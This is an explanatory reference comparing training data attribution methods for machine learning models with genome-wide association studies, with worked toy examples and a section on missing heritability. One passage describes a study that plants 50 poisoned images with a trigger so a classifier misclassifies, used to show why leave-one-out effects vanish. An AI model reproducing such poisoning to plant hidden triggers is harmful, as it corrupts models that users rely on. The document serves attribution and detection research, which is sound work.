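# Training data attribution and genome-wide association studies: which statistical lessons carry over

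## What do genetic association studies and data attribution try to find?

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the whole genome for places where differences in people's DNA go along with differences in a trait, such as height or disease risk. Training data attribution is a family of machine learning methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The two fields developed separately, but they share a statistical problem. An outcome has a huge number of possible contributors, and researchers want a separate number for each one.

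Geneticists have been running genome-wide association studies (GWAS) for about twenty years. Huang, McLean and Franke (2025), in *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies*, count from a 2005 study of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) analyzes 100,526 public GWAS from 4,250 publications. Geneticists have run into several statistical pitfalls in this work and found ways around some of them. People who study models may face the same pitfalls, or may have a method that avoids them altogether.

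### How an association study works

A variant is a position in the genome where people differ. Most variants in these studies are single-letter differences in DNA, called SNPs. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, a 2025 review, puts the number of common small variants above ten million. The alternative forms at one position are its alleles. People have two copies of most chromosomes, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. The list of those counts across all variants is the person's genotype. The trait is whatever the researchers measure in each person. It can be a number, such as blood pressure, or a diagnosis.

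The work goes in stages, which the 2026 review *Genetic Polymorphisms in Rheumatoid Arthritis* sets out in order. Researchers recruit people, record the trait and read the DNA, either by sequencing it or with a cheaper array that covers selected positions. They throw out unreliable readings and infer many of the unread variants from a reference panel of other people's genomes. Then they test the variants one at a time with a regression. For a measured trait, the version in *EmbedGEM*, a paper on choosing traits for genetic study, amounts to this:

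trait = baseline + β × (copies of the allele) + adjustments + residual

The adjustments cover things like age, sex and ancestry. The residual is everything else, including environment and luck. β is the variant's effect size, the average change in the trait for each extra copy of the allele. If β were 0.3 centimetres of height, people with two copies would be 0.6 centimetres taller on average than people with none, other things equal. For a disease, researchers compare how common the allele is in patients and in healthy people.

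Genetic association studies run this regression for each of millions of variants and rank the variants by the strength of the evidence that β is not zero. Only variants that pass a very strict threshold count as findings. Most common variants have small effects, so a study needs a great many participants to detect any.

A genome-wide association study produces a list of associations between genetic variants and a trait. Nearby variants on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium, so a variant can rank high merely because it is close to one that affects the trait. Researchers need further statistics and then experiments to find out which variant affects the trait and how.

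Genetic association data can be written as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each variant, where each cell records how many copies of an allele the person carries (0, 1 or 2). *Estimation of non-null SNP effect size distributions*, a paper on finding genes that matter for complex traits, uses this grid with an additive model, in which each copy of an allele shifts the trait by a fixed amount, whatever else the person carries. To predict the trait from DNA alone, researchers multiply each of a person's counts by the variant's estimated effect size and add the products. The sum is called a polygenic score.

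Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that genetic differences account for. Narrow-sense heritability includes only additive effects, which simply sum, and leaves out interactions, where the combined effect of two variants differs from the sum of their separate effects. *A fast algorithm for detecting gene-gene interactions in genome-wide association studies* (2015) calculates the share for individual effects, both additive effects and interactions. Heritability is a ratio of two variances, so it can change if the environment becomes more or less uniform. A figure of 0.8 for height would mean that genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height across the population, not that four fifths of each person's height comes from genes.

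### How data attribution works

Training gives a machine learning model its behaviour by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the attribution problem into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of the training data to credit, and how to measure influence. The pieces can be as small as a word fragment or as large as a whole dataset. Most research credits individual examples, which correspond most naturally to individual genetic variants.

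A researcher starts with a query, the model output or test input whose causes they want to find in the training data. They then choose a behaviour measure, which expresses the model's behaviour on the query as a number. For image classifiers, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses a margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. A large positive margin means the model is confidently right, and a negative margin means it is wrong. For language models, the measure is often the loss, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability.

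The basic counterfactual question in data attribution is how much the behaviour measure would change if one example were removed from the training set and the model were retrained from the start. That change is the leave-one-out effect. *Training Data Attribution*, a June 2024 report on whether such methods could help reduce extreme risks from AI, widens the question to removing or adding one or more examples. Anthropic's *Studying large language model generalization with influence functions* concerns the effect of adding a sequence to the training set.

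Nobody answers the question by brute force, because a training set of *n* examples would need far more than *n* retrainings. Two training runs on identical data produce different models, since the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, and one example's effect can easily disappear in that noise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculate that estimating each effect on a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² runs per example. With 50,000 examples and σ at 0.1, that is 100 runs for each, or five million in all. A dataset of 50,000 small images is tiny by the standards of a language model, whose developers can seldom afford to repeat the full training run even once.

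A further problem, which more computing power would not solve, is that the leave-one-out effect on the full training set is often close to zero, even for examples that clearly matter. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 so that a model would misclassify any picture containing a certain trigger. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the wrong prediction. The poisoned images caused the error, but no single one was necessary because the others were enough to cause it.

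Researchers avoid this problem in two main ways. One is to train many models on random subsets of the data and use every model to learn about every example at once. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers this way, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. They recorded which images each model had seen as a list of ones and zeros, which this report calls an inclusion vector, and regressed the margin on it. The fitted regression is called a linear datamodel. The other way is to use an influence function, which avoids retraining by using derivatives to estimate what would happen if one example had slightly more or less weight in training.

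### The correspondence

The random-subset method closely resembles a GWAS. The data again form a grid, with a row for each trained model, a column for each training example and a 1 or 0 in each cell. The researcher then regresses an outcome on the columns.

No published work seems to develop this comparison at length, and the correspondence in the table is this reference's own analysis. But researchers have borrowed individual tools and terms. Lin and colleagues limit false discoveries with knockoffs, which are fake predictors that have no effect by construction. A real example counts only if it scores higher than its fake counterpart. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023) applies knockoffs to genetic variants. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) uses "epistasis", the geneticists' word for interaction, to mean the effect of disabling two parts of a network together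 minus the sum of the effects of disabling each. *PhyloLM* (2024) defines "genes" and "alleles" for language models to draw family trees of models. Neither of these last two papers is about training examples.

| Genetic association study | Data attribution with retrained models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Model trained on one subset | A researcher can make more models on demand |
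| Genotype: 0, 1 or 2 copies at each variant | Inclusion vector: 1 or 0 for each example | An example is either in or out, with nothing between |
| Trait | Behaviour measure for one query | The same models serve for any number of queries |
| Effect size of a variant | Attribution score of an example | The score belongs to one query only |
| Environment and chance | Training randomness | Environment can differ between ancestral groups; a random seed has no such tie to the subset |
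| Polygenic score | Summed attribution scores | The sum can predict a model that nobody has trained |
| Heritability | Share of the variation between models that comes from which examples they saw | The share depends on how the researcher draws the subsets |

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic that both fields rely on. The query is a photograph of a husky, the right answer is "dog", and the likely wrong answer is "wolf". A researcher trains eight models, varying which of four examples are in the training set and keeping the rest of the set fixed. The four examples are another husky (A), a spaniel (B), a grey wolf (C) and a teapot (D), all correctly labelled. The researcher then records each model's margin on the query.

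| Model | A (husky) | B (spaniel) | C (wolf) | D (teapot) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Models 1, 5, 6 and 7 were trained on the husky, and their mean margin is (2.4 + 2.1 + 3.5 + 1.6) / 4 = 2.4. The other four were not, and their mean is (1.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.4. The husky's estimated effect is the difference, 2.0. The same calculation gives 0.85 for the spaniel, −1.15 for the wolf and 0.10 for the teapot. The teapot's figure is probably just training randomness, though eight models are too few to be sure.

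Feldman and Zhang score examples the same way, but use accuracy instead of the margin. An example's score is the share of models trained on it that got the query right, minus the share of models trained without it that did. They trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, another set of small images.

The subtraction works because the spaniel, the wolf and the teapot were each used to train two of the four models with the husky and two of the four without it, so their additive contributions cancel. Random sampling gives approximately this balance when the number of models is large. Lin and colleagues prove the general version: if each example enters a subset independently at random, its coefficient in the best linear regression equals, up to a known constant, the average difference the example makes.

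The sum of the effects is the counterpart of a polygenic score. The toy regression predicts a margin of 0.5 for a model trained on none of the four examples, and 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.85 − 1.15 + 0.10 = 2.3 for a model trained on all four. The researcher can check the second prediction by training a ninth model. If its margin were 1.2, noise might explain part of the gap, but the examples might also interact.

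### Where the correspondence breaks

Geneticists study existing populations, in which nobody has assigned alleles at random. An allele can therefore be more common in a group that also eats differently or lives in a colder place, and a regression may attribute the diet's effect to the allele. A modeller can draw random subsets of the training data. Lin and colleagues take their design from randomised experiments such as drug trials, which gives their coefficients a causal meaning that ordinary GWAS coefficients lack. The modeller can also delete the husky and train again, whereas a geneticist cannot rerun a person's life with one letter of DNA changed.

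This is a big advantage, and my guess would be that it disposes of some of the genetic pitfalls entirely.

However, it is mostly available for small models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes retraining-based methods as costly and difficult to scale. Ilyas and colleagues had six models for every training example, whereas even a genetic study of a million people has fewer participants than there are common variants. In the table's terms, a large language model is usually like a GWAS with a single participant, because there is only one model, trained once on nearly everything its developers chose to include.

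Influence functions are appealing because they need only that one model, and Anthropic has applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. But an influence function is a derivative, not an effect estimated across a population. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between the continuous and discrete influence of a training example. Continuous influence is the rate at which the outcome changes as the example's weight in training changes by an infinitesimal amount. Discrete influence is the change in the outcome when the example is added or removed entirely. A GWAS coefficient resembles discrete influence, averaged over many backgrounds. The closest biological match for continuous influence would be a calculation, from one person's physiology, of how blood pressure would respond if a single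 gene became very slightly more active.

Warnings from genetics about how to sample people therefore do not apply directly to influence functions, whose errors typically come from approximation. The standard derivation assumes that the loss function has a single lowest point, as Deng and colleagues explain, and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a large neural network.

Ilyas and colleagues stress that a datamodel describes the whole class of models that a training procedure would produce, and a GWAS likewise estimates averages over a population. Someone who wants to know why a particular chatbot gave a particular answer is asking about a single model, and an accurate average over thousands of other models could still be wrong about that one.

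## How is the influence of a training example computed?

Researchers who have only one trained model usually start from the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depends on any single data point, and Koh and Liang (2017) introduced it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Most later attribution methods, with the main exception of linear datamodels, either approximate the influence function with less computation or aim to avoid its assumptions.

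### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on example z. Training on n examples looks for the θ with the lowest average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Call that lowest point θ̂. The slope there is zero in every direction, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0, where ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The lowest point moves to θ̂ + Δ, and the slope of the new objective has to be zero there:

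∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small too, and ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Dropping the terms much smaller than ε leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so:

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

That is the shift in the parameters. What the researcher wants is the shift in a behaviour measure f, such as the margin on a query. By the chain rule, that takes one more multiplication, by the gradient of f. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

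influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The training gradient, ∇L, describes how the example's loss changes with the parameters, and the query gradient, ∇f, describes which parameter changes matter for the query. The inverse Hessian describes how easily the parameters move in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. An example has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that barely affects the loss on the others. Deleting an example is equivalent to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is the influence multiplied by −1/n.

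### A regression with four examples

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it predicts y as θx, with loss ½(y − θx)², and its training set is four (x, y) pairs: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5). The best θ is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 20/10 = 2. The Hessian is the average of x², or 2.5. Let the behaviour measure be the prediction at x = 3, which is 6 and has a gradient of 3 with respect to θ.

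For the example (2, 5), the model predicts 4 and misses by 1, and the training gradient is −2. The influence is therefore −3 × (1/2.5) × (−2) = 2.4, and the predicted effect of deleting the example is −2.4/4 = −0.6. Refitting the model to the other three pairs gives θ = 10/6 and a prediction of 5, so the real effect is −1.0.

| Example removed | Predicted change in the prediction at x = 3 | Real change after refitting |
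|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| (1, 3) | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| (2, 3) | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| (2, 5) | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are all too small in magnitude, and those for x = 2 are much too small. Each of those two examples supplies 4/10 of the sum of x², a share called its leverage, so deleting one removes much of the resistance that H measured. In this simple model, dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage corrects it exactly: −0.6/(1 − 0.4) = −1.0.

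In a large dataset, a typical example has very little leverage. With a hundred copies of each pair, the formula predicts −0.00600 for removing one copy of (2, 5), and refitting gives −0.00602.

### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation needs a Hessian that has an inverse, as well as the single lowest point mentioned earlier. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) states that the Hessian must be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

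Large networks usually don't meet this condition. Many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions, which means its curvature matrix has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting. At that point the loss can curve downwards in some directions.

The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang tried it on a network with 2,616 parameters that classified handwritten digits and had not converged after 500,000 training steps. The predicted and actual effects of removing an example had a correlation of 0.86. However, they checked only the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence, and after each removal they continued training from the existing parameters. Their test therefore could not show whether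 a network trained without the example from the start would have developed differently.

Later researchers found that influence functions often match full retraining poorly. Anthropic therefore adopts a more modest target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), from earlier work by Juhan Bae and others. The PBRF describes how a trained model changes if one example gets more weight, with penalties for changing the model's other outputs or moving its parameters far. Its formula replaces H in the old one with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that is never negative, and λI is the damping. This matrix always has an inverse. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that influence scores may still track the PBRF when they disagree with exact retraining.

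The PBRF concerns small adjustments to an existing model rather than the whole training process, and Anthropic expects it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

### Fitting the calculation to a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. But the formula uses only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient. A researcher can compute that product once per query, then take its dot product with each training gradient by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

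LiSSA, an older algorithm, approaches the product through repeated small corrections. It often needs thousands of rounds, and each costs at least as much as computing a gradient. Anthropic instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which builds a compressed version of the curvature once and reuses it for every query:

1. Treat the network's layers as independent, so that the matrix breaks up into one block per layer.
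2. Within a layer, treat the signals coming in as independent of the gradients coming back. The block then factors into two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two million entries replace 10¹².
3. Compute the eigenvectors of the small matrices, which together give a set of directions for the whole block, and measure the curvature along each direction afresh. This corrects some of the error from step 2.
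4. Add the damping to each of those curvatures, after which inverting the matrix is just division.

Anthropic found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. Accuracy here means agreement with the PBRF, and Anthropic did not test how well the PBRF captures the effects of training. The calculation also covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each word fragment separately, and left out the attention layers, which carry information between fragments. In a test on a small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.612 for EK-FAC with both kinds of layer and 0.523 with the perceptron layers alone.

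Computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would also take as much compute as pretraining, and the naive method repeats this for every query. Anthropic's first shortcut was to keep only the 10,000 sequences with the most distinctive wording in common with the query, but this can miss the most interesting cases, where a model generalises from text that looks quite different. The second was to compress the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, so that one pass over the training data was enough for all of them. Even then, Anthropic could search only a fraction of the data and probably missed some sequences with more influence than any it found.

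### Comparing compressed gradients

Gradient similarity takes less compute because it leaves out the curvature and scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. Up to a constant, this score approximates the effect of taking one more training step on that example.

In the four-example regression, H was a single number, so dropping it would not have changed the ranking. With many parameters, dropping it can change the ranking. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they dropped the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the harmful images were actually 7s.

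Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, keep a form of the curvature but shrink the gradients first. They replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, which turns it into something like a logistic regression with the gradients as inputs. Then they compress each gradient to a much shorter list by random projection, which mixes the entries in a way that roughly preserves dot products. A standard formula for logistic regression then estimates the effect of leaving each example out. In simplified form:

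score of example i = φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ is a compressed gradient, Φ is the stack of compressed gradients for the whole training set, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example i. The middle term stands in for the inverse Hessian. Because of the last term, an example the model already gets right with near certainty scores close to zero. The full formula also divides by one minus a leverage term, like the 1 − 0.4 in the regression. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that Park and colleagues could drop this division without making the scores less predictive. TRAK averages over a handful of models to reduce noise from training randomness.

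In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) derive mathematically how much error each step adds. They find that the leave-one-out formula adds little error, while the linear approximation adds an error of the same order as the influence it is supposed to estimate. The approximation still separates large influences from small ones, so TRAK can identify the most influential examples even though its exact ranking is unreliable.

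Random projection can destroy the separation between real signal and background. Tong and colleagues compare a query identical to a training example with a query unrelated to the training set. If projection reduces d parameters to k numbers, the influence scales with k/d in the identical case, but with the square root of k/d in the unrelated case. Keeping a hundredth of the dimensions therefore cuts the real signal a hundredfold and the background only tenfold.

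One simulation with 200 parameters used the ratio of a weak influence from the identical case (the 5th percentile) to a strong one from the unrelated case (the 95th percentile). A ratio above one means the two sets of influences barely overlap.

| Stage | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After the linear approximation and leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| After projection to 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
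| After projection to 25% | 0.89 |
| After projection to 10% | 0.42 |

The main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, and large networks often have more. However, the results of experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with the theorems.

TrackStar, a 2024 method from Google researchers for searching the pretraining data of language models, also compares randomly projected gradients after a curvature correction. It differs from TRAK mainly in scaling every gradient to the same length. Without that step, an unusual document with a very large gradient can rank highly for many unrelated queries.

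### Following the training run

The methods described so far mostly examine a model after training has finished. Another family follows the model through training, so it does not need the model to have reached a minimum. The simplest of these methods, TracIn, uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, it multiplies the dot product of the training gradient and the query gradient by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). It then adds up the results across checkpoints.

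TracIn ignores what happens to an example's effect after the step that produced it. A fuller calculation carries the effect forward. If an example enters at step t of ordinary gradient descent, its removal from that step changes the final behaviour measure by approximately:

η ∇f(final θ)ᵀ × [(I − ηH) for every later step, multiplied together] × ∇L(z, θ at step t)

Here η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix, and H is the curvature at each step. In the four-example regression, H was 2.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, every later step multiplies the disturbance by 1 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.75, so less than 6% of it is left after ten steps.

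Near a minimum, following the training run for long enough gives the same result as the influence function, though the two can differ elsewhere. In the arithmetic above, if the example has extra weight at every step of a long run, the surviving contributions add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 0.4, which is exactly 1/H.

SOURCE, which Zhu and Cangelosi describe as a hybrid of the two approaches, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, drops that simplification and differentiates the final output through every step of one fixed training run, so the derivative is essentially exact. Predicting the effect of removing a whole example still requires extrapolating linearly from an infinitesimal change.

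Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where methods of this kind go wrong. To get a reference value, they left an example out of a single training step, replayed the rest of the run and recorded the change in the final loss. The largest mismatch between the formula and real training came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to a running record of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared rank correlations with the reference:

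| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

As the last row shows, scores can be inaccurate even with the right optimiser. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move further from the point where the linear approximation is exact, and with the number of training steps that follow the example, because errors accumulate. Scores are therefore most trustworthy for examples used shortly before the end of training. This is a problem for studying pretraining, where most of the data is used much earlier.

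### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by replacing the single trained model with many similar ones. They sample parameter settings near the trained model, favouring those that fit the training data well. The influence of an example is minus the covariance, across these settings, between the loss on that example and the behaviour measure. If settings that do better on a training sentence also tend to give the query's answer a higher probability, the sentence has a positive influence on that probability. Flat directions don't break the calculation, because it never divides by the curvature.

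This resembles a GWAS more than the original formula does, because it relies on how two quantities vary together across a population. But the members of this population differ in their parameters and all share one training set, so there are no inclusion vectors to compare. Kreer and colleagues put the current limits at roughly 3 billion parameters and 50 million word fragments, and they do not yet have a settled way to choose the sampling settings.

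### Linear datamodels

A linear datamodel, the regression of the margin on the inclusion vector, needs no derivatives. Across all their retrained models, Ilyas and colleagues choose a weight for every training example so as to minimise:

average of (predicted margin − real margin)² + penalty × (sum of the weights' absolute sizes)

The predicted margin is a sum of weights plus a constant, as in the husky example. The penalty makes this a LASSO regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues chose LASSO because they expected a prediction to depend on only some training examples, and they tuned the penalty's strength separately for each query. They predicted the margin rather than whether the model was right because a yes-or-no outcome discards the model's confidence and suits linear regression poorly.

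Unlike an ordinary GWAS, a datamodel fits all its weights together.

The 300,000 CIFAR-10 models took about 59 days of processor time. Ilyas and colleagues also trained 1.5 million models on subsets of 10% of the training set, and another 1.35 million on subsets of 20% and 75%. They used the same models to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images. On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the real margins, when those margins were averaged over training runs to remove the noise.

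### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but often too computationally demanding to use. To compare methods that need less computation, they turned the same idea into a test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher trains models on random subsets of a fixed size and records the behaviour measure for each model. For every subset, the researcher also adds up the attribution scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the recorded measures, averaged over queries. It is 1 if the sums rank the models correctly and about 0 if they do no better than chance. Usually 100 to 500 models are enough, far fewer than it takes to fit a datamodel.

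In the husky example, the regression gave scores of 2.0 for the other husky (A), 0.85 for the spaniel (B), −1.15 for the wolf (C) and 0.10 for the teapot (D). The table below gives invented margins for five new models, each trained on two of the four examples. The last column comes from a worse method that swaps the scores of A and B.

| Examples in training set | Real margin (rank) | Sum of scores (rank) | Sum with A and B swapped (rank) |
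|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3.0 (1) | 2.85 (1) | 2.85 (1) |
| A, D | 2.7 (2) | 2.10 (2) | 0.95 (3) |
| A, C | 1.5 (3) | 0.85 (4) | −0.30 (5) |
| B, D | 1.2 (4) | 0.95 (3) | 2.10 (2) |
| B, C | 0.1 (5) | −0.30 (5) | 0.85 (4) |

For five models without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences)/120. The regression's scores put two neighbouring models in the wrong order, so the sum is 2 and the LDS is 0.9. For the swapped scores, the sum is 10 and the LDS is 0.5.

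A high LDS does not mean that the estimated effects are the right size, because multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS unchanged. Computing the LDS also involves adding up the scores of a group of examples to predict their combined effect, which can be inaccurate when the examples interact. Finally, the LDS favors datamodels, because their weights come from a regression on very similar data.

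Park and colleagues found that, by this measure, influence-function methods did much worse than datamodels on standard image and language tasks, while TRAK could match datamodels in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. TRAK can do well on this test despite the errors that Tong and colleagues found in it, because the LDS ranks sums over large subsets, where errors in individual scores can partly cancel.

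### When exact answers disagree

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that two methods that rank the training examples differently may both be right, because "influence" is not fully defined until the researcher specifies three things: the behaviour measure, the intervention on the training example, and the training process assumed to follow the intervention. The methods in this section differ widely in the last two.

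| Method | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Give the example extra weight | One further training step |
| TracIn | Give the example extra weight | Separate steps, added up over checkpoints |
| Influence function | Give it infinitesimally more weight | Settle into the nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Remove it | Retrain |
| Linear datamodel | Include or exclude it in random subsets | Retrain from the start |

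Li and colleagues tested the argument on a logistic regression trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With the penalty they used, the model's loss has a single minimum, which they could find almost exactly, so the usual explanations for disagreement, multiple minima and incomplete training, do not apply. They then ranked 1,000 training examples for each query, changing one part of the specification at a time. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

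| Comparison | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Behaviour measure: loss or margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour measure: loss or logit (the raw score for one class) | 0.408 |
| Intervention: removing the example or giving it extra weight | 0.980 to 0.771, falling as the weight grows |
| Training process: one step or five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process: one step or the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

An influence function computes the inverse-Hessian response, here with a little damping. The ranking of examples by this response was almost unrelated to their ranking by the effect of one training step. A single step moves the parameters along the example's gradient. When the parameters settle into a new minimum, they can move much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so different examples rank highest.

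The two rankings agree more at the top, however. Their top 5% lists shared 38% of their members, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For someone who only wants a shortlist, the 0.043 therefore understates the agreement.

A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a similar figure, 0.058, for the same comparison. In this network, removing an example also produced almost unrelated rankings to giving it extra weight, although the two rankings had mostly agreed in the logistic regression.

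Part of this problem also arises in genetics, where a study of a diagnosis and a study of a blood test for the same disease can rank variants differently without either being wrong. But the intervention and the training process have no obvious counterpart in an ordinary GWAS, where a coefficient always compares people who differ by one copy of an allele.

For language models, the examples that an attribution method finds can depend on the behaviour measure. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with worked explanations, after giving 500 of the examples wrong answers and another 500 irrelevant explanations. They scored detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.1. When the behaviour measure was the logit or margin of the answer, the attribution methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers. When it was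 the loss on the explanation, the same methods scored 0.11 to 0.13, barely better than guessing.

For the irrelevant explanations, the preference reversed. Gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the loss on the explanation and only 0.242 with the answer margin.

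## Where did the missing heritability go?

By 2008, genome-wide association studies (GWAS) had linked hundreds of variants to diseases and other traits, but the variants explained surprisingly little of the variation in those traits. The standard example became height, which family studies had found to be about 80% heritable. The 40 or so locations in the genome that GWAS had linked to height explained about 5% of the variation. The first workshop on the problem took place in 2008, according to NHGRI (2019), the US government's genome research institute. Maher's *Personal genomes* (2008), an article in *Nature*, had the phrase "missing heritability" in its subtitle, and that became the problem's usual name.

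In *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) compared several traits and found that the number of known genetic locations was a poor guide to how much of a trait's heritability those locations explained.

| Trait | Locations found | Share explained | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 5 | 50% | Extra risk to patients' siblings |
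| Crohn's disease | 32 | 20% | Genetic risk |
| Type 2 diabetes | 18 | 6% | Extra risk to patients' siblings |
| Height | 40 | 5% | All variation in the trait |
| Fasting glucose | 4 | 1.5% | All variation in the trait |

Manolio and colleagues listed several possible explanations for the missing heritability: variants with effects too small to detect, rare variants that the arrays of the time missed, large insertions and deletions, undetected interactions, and effects of family environment mistaken for genetic effects. They also warned that if a heritability estimate was too high, no set of variants could explain all of it.

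### Three different totals

The debate is easier to follow with separate names for three quantities, each a share of the variation in a trait:

- The **detected share** is what the variants that pass the GWAS threshold explain.
- The **measured share** is what all the variants in the dataset explain together, including those too weak to pass.
- The **family estimate** is the heritability that researchers infer from how alike relatives are, without looking at any particular variant.

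The best-known family estimate of heritability comes from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share half on average, so researchers double the difference between the trait's correlation in identical twins and its correlation in fraternal twins. If identical twins' heights had a correlation of 0.8 and fraternal twins' heights 0.5, the heritability estimate would be 0.6. This assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins do.

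The detected share is usually far below the measured share, which is usually far below the twin estimate. *Open problems in human trait genetics* treats these gaps as separate problems. The first gap is expected when effects are weak and samples are too small. But if the measured share is below the twin estimate, at least one of the two methods has failed in some way.

### Adding up effects without finding the variants

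Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, estimated how much of the variation in height the measured variants explain, using 3,925 people who were not close relatives. The method, later named GREML, relies on slight differences in how much DNA strangers share. If strangers who are genetically a little more alike are also a little closer in height, then the measured variants must matter, even if we don't know which ones.

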